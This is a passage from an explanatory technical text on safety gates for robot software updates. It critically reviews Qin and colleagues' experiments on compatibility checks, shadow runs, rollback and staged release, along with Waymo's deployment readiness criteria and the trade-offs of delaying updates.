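The consequences of failing a compatibility check depend on the problem and the setting. A version with an incompatible interface is rejected immediately, while one with excessive permissions is rejected or sent to a human for review. A version with worrying behaviour can continue only in the sandbox or a shadow run. If recovery is weak, the version may take control only with a rollback ready. A version that has full control in simulation might need a person's approval before it works near people.

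### Faults planted on purpose

Qin and colleagues tested this process on a simulated arm with three skills: grasping, aligning and placing. For each skill, they made six good updates and eight faulty ones. The faults included changed interfaces, wider permissions and behavioural regressions, such as more aggressive movement or longer retry loops.

The compatibility checks accepted all 18 good updates and blocked 18 of the 24 faulty ones, including all 6 behavioural regressions. The other 6 faulty updates had marginal faults and passed the checks, but the paper reports that later stages caught them.

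The checks caught six out of six regressions, but only two of these were different, because the researchers gave all three skills the same faults and the scores were identical. Checks that missed 78% of such faults would still have about a 5% chance of catching two out of two.

The two regressions were also easy to spot. Their behavioural scores, where 1 is best, were 0.78 and 0.80 in a representative run, while every good update scored at least 0.99. The two types of marginal fault scored 0.92 and 0.93. One of them raised the anomaly rate by 4 percentage points, just under the 5-point threshold, and a real regression could easily be that subtle.

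Detection depended heavily on the thresholds. The checks caught only 37.5% of the faults when the researchers loosened all the thresholds by 10%, and every fault when they tightened them by 10%.

The researchers acknowledge that they built the faults to break the properties their checks measure. They suggest testing with faults that arise during reinforcement learning, when nobody knows in advance what will go wrong. Such tests would be much closer to the situation of the mug engineers, who did not intend the arm to hit the shelf.

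### Immediate replacement and staged release

The researchers also compared never updating the robot, installing each new version immediately, and releasing in stages. They ran each approach 15 times with different random seeds, for six rounds of updates. The table gives the averages for the final round. "Unsafe activation" is the share of activated versions that led to unsafe behaviour.

| | No updates | Immediate replacement | Staged release |
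|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activation | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The difference in unsafe activation is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). The difference in success is less certain (p = 0.094), with a 95% interval from 11.2 points lower under staged release to 0.6 points higher. The paper calls the success rates comparable, but also says the figures are consistent with a real drop in success under staged release.

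Staged release may give up much of the improvement in success. Compared with never updating, it gained 1.9 points, about a quarter of the 7.4 points gained by immediate replacement. Some of the lost success may have come from faulty versions that no owner would want, but the paper does not separate that part from the rest.

Another table in the same paper gives unsafe activation under immediate replacement as 40% rather than 60%. The number of runs probably explains the difference. The spread in both tables suggests each run scored either 0% or 100%, so 60% would be 9 of 15 runs and 40% would be 2 of 5. The rate also depends on which update arrives, since it had reached 100% in the fourth round. The contrast with staged release is clear, but the 60% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many updates would be unsafe elsewhere.

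All the experiments used simulation, and it is unclear how much physics they included. According to the paper, checking one version takes about 7 milliseconds in "the simulated environment" but 2 to 5 seconds with the physics engine. If the main results came from the faster setup, the "more aggressive" versions may never have pushed on a simulated object.

The researchers also estimated what each stage contributes. With every stage in place, unsafe activation was 0%. They estimated that it would be 6.2% without shadow runs, 8.3% without rollback, 10.4% without monitoring, 12.5% without the sandbox, and 16.7% with only the interface and permission checks. They calculated these figures from records of the full process instead of running each reduced version. In one passage they report rerunning two of the reduced versions and finding differences of under 2 points, but in another they list such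 reruns as future work. The estimates make it plausible that several stages help, but are too weak to rank the stages.

### What a shadow run can show

The shadow runs found eight cases of unstable retries per seed, where the sandbox found none. They also found 17 cases per seed of behaviour drifting towards or past a policy limit, beyond the 24 that the sandbox had found. The shadow runs supplied about 40% of all detections. That figure excludes any regressions that both stages missed, so the share of real regressions found is unknown.

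An ordinary shadow run cannot show the consequences of actions the robot never takes. Suppose the new mug controller raises the mug 1 mm more per step than the old one. If the new controller moved the arm, the mug would be 2 cm higher after 20 steps (one second). In the shadow run, the old controller moves the arm, so each of the new controller's proposals starts from where the old controller has put it. The log records 20 disagreements of 1 mm, but the mug never rises the extra 2 cm.

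The 27-newton impact with the shelf and the retry after it would not happen either. The engineers could see that the new controller would have approached quickly, but they could not measure the force of a collision that did not happen.

Shadow runs can also raise false alarms. If the old controller carries the mug to the left of a bottle and the new one would have gone to the right, the new one may propose a sharp turn. It would not have needed that turn if it had been in control from the start.

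Qin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by running the new version in a parallel simulator, because two versions cannot drive the same arm. The new version can fail and try again there, which probably explains how their shadow runs found unstable retries. For a real robot, the simulator would have to copy the scene accurately and predict what happens when the mug touches the shelf.

Shadow runs work best when a mistake is visible in a single decision. In a shadow run of Waymo's August 2025 release, the new software would have proposed driving off beside a stopped school bus while the old software waited, and engineers could have seen the disagreement without the car moving. The Cruise car's second movement would have been much harder to find this way, because it followed a collision, and the old version would have had to get into one first.

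### Monitoring and rollback

Once the new version has control, the engineers can see its real consequences, but they may take a while to notice a problem. Suppose they know that the old mug controller is unsafe in 15% of rollouts, and the new one is in fact unsafe in 20.5%. They would need about 280 rollouts for an 80% chance of detecting the increase with a single test at the 5% level. A kitchen that places 50 mugs a day would take nearly six days to collect them, and would have about 16 extra unsafe rollouts by then. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing before release, though it can reveal conditions that nobody thought to test.

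Qin and colleagues tested whether rolling back to the old version of a controller restores safe operation. They activated new versions and then added sensor noise, slower motors, unfamiliar object positions or all three. Rollback restored safe operation in 79.6% of 240 attempts, and the success rate was similar for every kind of disturbance.

A real robot might do worse than a simulated one. The researchers point out that the simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a physical arm may have to free itself from whatever it is touching. Switching controllers while the arm is carrying a mug could also cause a jolt, so the arm should normally reach a safe state before the switch.

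A team can only roll back a release if the old version is still available and compatible with the rest of the system. Tesla restored an earlier version on some cars within hours of the faulty FSD Beta release. A team that has since changed its camera software or deleted the old weights may not be able to do this. The engineers should therefore practise a rollback before the release, including with the robot in awkward positions.

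### Version changes in EmbodiedGovBench

In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin and colleagues also measure the safety of upgrades. In 25 simulated household scenarios, they changed a skill's version, permissions or availability while the robot was performing a task. The benchmark records whether the system detects the change, whether it then violates the new permissions, and how well it adapts its plan.

Two of the four planners tested imitate published methods: SayCan, which picks actions that look feasible, and Code as Policies, which writes code to control the robot. The third considers only task success, and the fourth adds checks on permissions and versions to the third.

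| Planner | Upgrades detected | Permission violation rate | Adaptation score (0 to 1) | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan-style | 68% | 28% | 0 | 100% |
| Code as Policies-style | 40% | 46.7% | 0 | 100% |
| Task success only | 40% | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| With added checks | 100% | 0% | 0.32 | 80% |

All three planners without the checks completed every task, so task success did not reveal the violations. The fourth planner's low adaptation score shows that noticing an upgrade is much easier than making a new plan.

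These measures would not detect the regression in the mug controller. The new version uses the same permissions as the old one and fits into the same plans, so it could pass every upgrade test while hitting the shelf harder.

The benchmark's overall score also illustrates the problem with weighted sums. It averages four scores, one of which measures recovery. The planner that considers only task success scored 0.998 for recovery, although it just retries blindly after a fault. That score accounts for over two-fifths of the planner's overall score of 0.577. The researchers admit that the recovery scenarios were not demanding enough, and advise readers to look at the separate scores.

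### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether its cars are ready, and says that each has a distinct role (Waymo, 2025). *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favaro, 2025) sets out the company's guidelines for approving a deployment, which concern the risk that remains after testing and other precautions. Waymo (2025) also says that the industry has not agreed on how to judge readiness.

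Waymo's release criteria cover whether the system meets its requirements, performs well where it will operate, deals with known risks and has monitoring that can find new ones. According to a company statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), the criteria combine numerical results with expert judgement because no single measure is enough. This sounds more like a set of requirements that must each be met than a weighted sum. After release, Waymo checks whether the cars still meet the measures it used to approve the release, a practice that *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described.

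Waymo published the guidelines in May 2025, three months before the release that made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses. Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles* reports that the company applies its method before major software upgrades. Either the August release counted as major and the process missed the fault, or it counted as minor and a change to how the software predicts other road users avoided the full review. In both cases, the criteria protect children at a bus stop only if someone tests the new version beside a stopped bus.

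Ando suggests making such gaps visible by having developers publish a card that lists what they measured and, just as clearly, what they did not. For the mug controller, the developers might note on the card that nobody had tested the arm with a person reaching across the shelf. The owner could then keep people away from the arm or ask for another test.

### What gates cost

A strict gate can reject many good versions. In another experiment, Qin and colleagues applied different thresholds for simulation, real robots and spaces shared with people. The process caught every faulty version in all three settings, but a measure labelled "FAR" rose from 54.4% in simulation to 64.4% in shared spaces.

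The paper defines FAR as the share of faulty versions that the process wrongly activates, which would be zero if it caught them all. The accompanying text instead treats FAR as the share of good versions that the process rejected. The reported values fit this second reading, because they correspond to whole numbers of versions out of 90, the total number of good versions in five runs, but not out of the 120 faulty ones. So the process probably rejected over half of the good versions, although the earlier screening test had rejected none.

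Rejecting or delaying a new version can also cause harm if it is safer than the one in use. Suppose a kitchen arm places 50 mugs a day and a typical good update lowers the rate of unsafe rollouts by 5 points. Each day of delay then adds 2.5 unsafe rollouts. Suppose also that one update in five is bad, and that a bad update raises the rate by 5.5 points and goes unnoticed for 30 days. Each bad update then adds about 82 unsafe rollouts.

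If testing catches three-quarters of the bad updates, it prevents an average of $0.2\times0.75\times82.5$, or about 12, unsafe rollouts per update. Each day of testing causes an average of $0.8\times2.5$, or 2, unsafe rollouts. Testing therefore prevents more harm than it causes if it takes less than about six days. Simulated tests can often finish overnight, well within this limit, but a month of physical trials would exceed it. The balance would change if a bad update could seriously injure someone.

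Urgent fixes, such as Waymo's for school buses, are harder to decide on because the current version is already known to be dangerous. Restricting the robot while engineers test the fix can prevent harm without rushing out new software. For example, if late camera images make the arm hit the shelf, the arm can pause whenever images are late.

A gate for each kind of harm can also block a version that is safer overall. If an update causes a few more light knocks against the shelf but halves the number of dropped mugs, most owners would want it. Engineers can avoid this problem by using strict gates only for serious harms and weighing minor harms against each other. They should decide which harms are minor before they see the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to classify any harm that failed its gate as minor.

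The engineers could also release the new mug controller only for the conditions in which it does well. In the 100 nominal cases, it created three violations and removed three, while success rose from 84% to 93%. The robot could use the new controller when images arrive on time and the old one when they are late, as long as it can detect the delay and switch safely. The nominal tests are not yet enough to support even this limited release, because by the earlier non-inferiority formula they do not rule out an increase of up to 4 percentage points in unsafe rollouts. If violations kept appearing and disappearing at the same rates, the engineers would need about 410 nominal cases to show that the increase was below 2 points.
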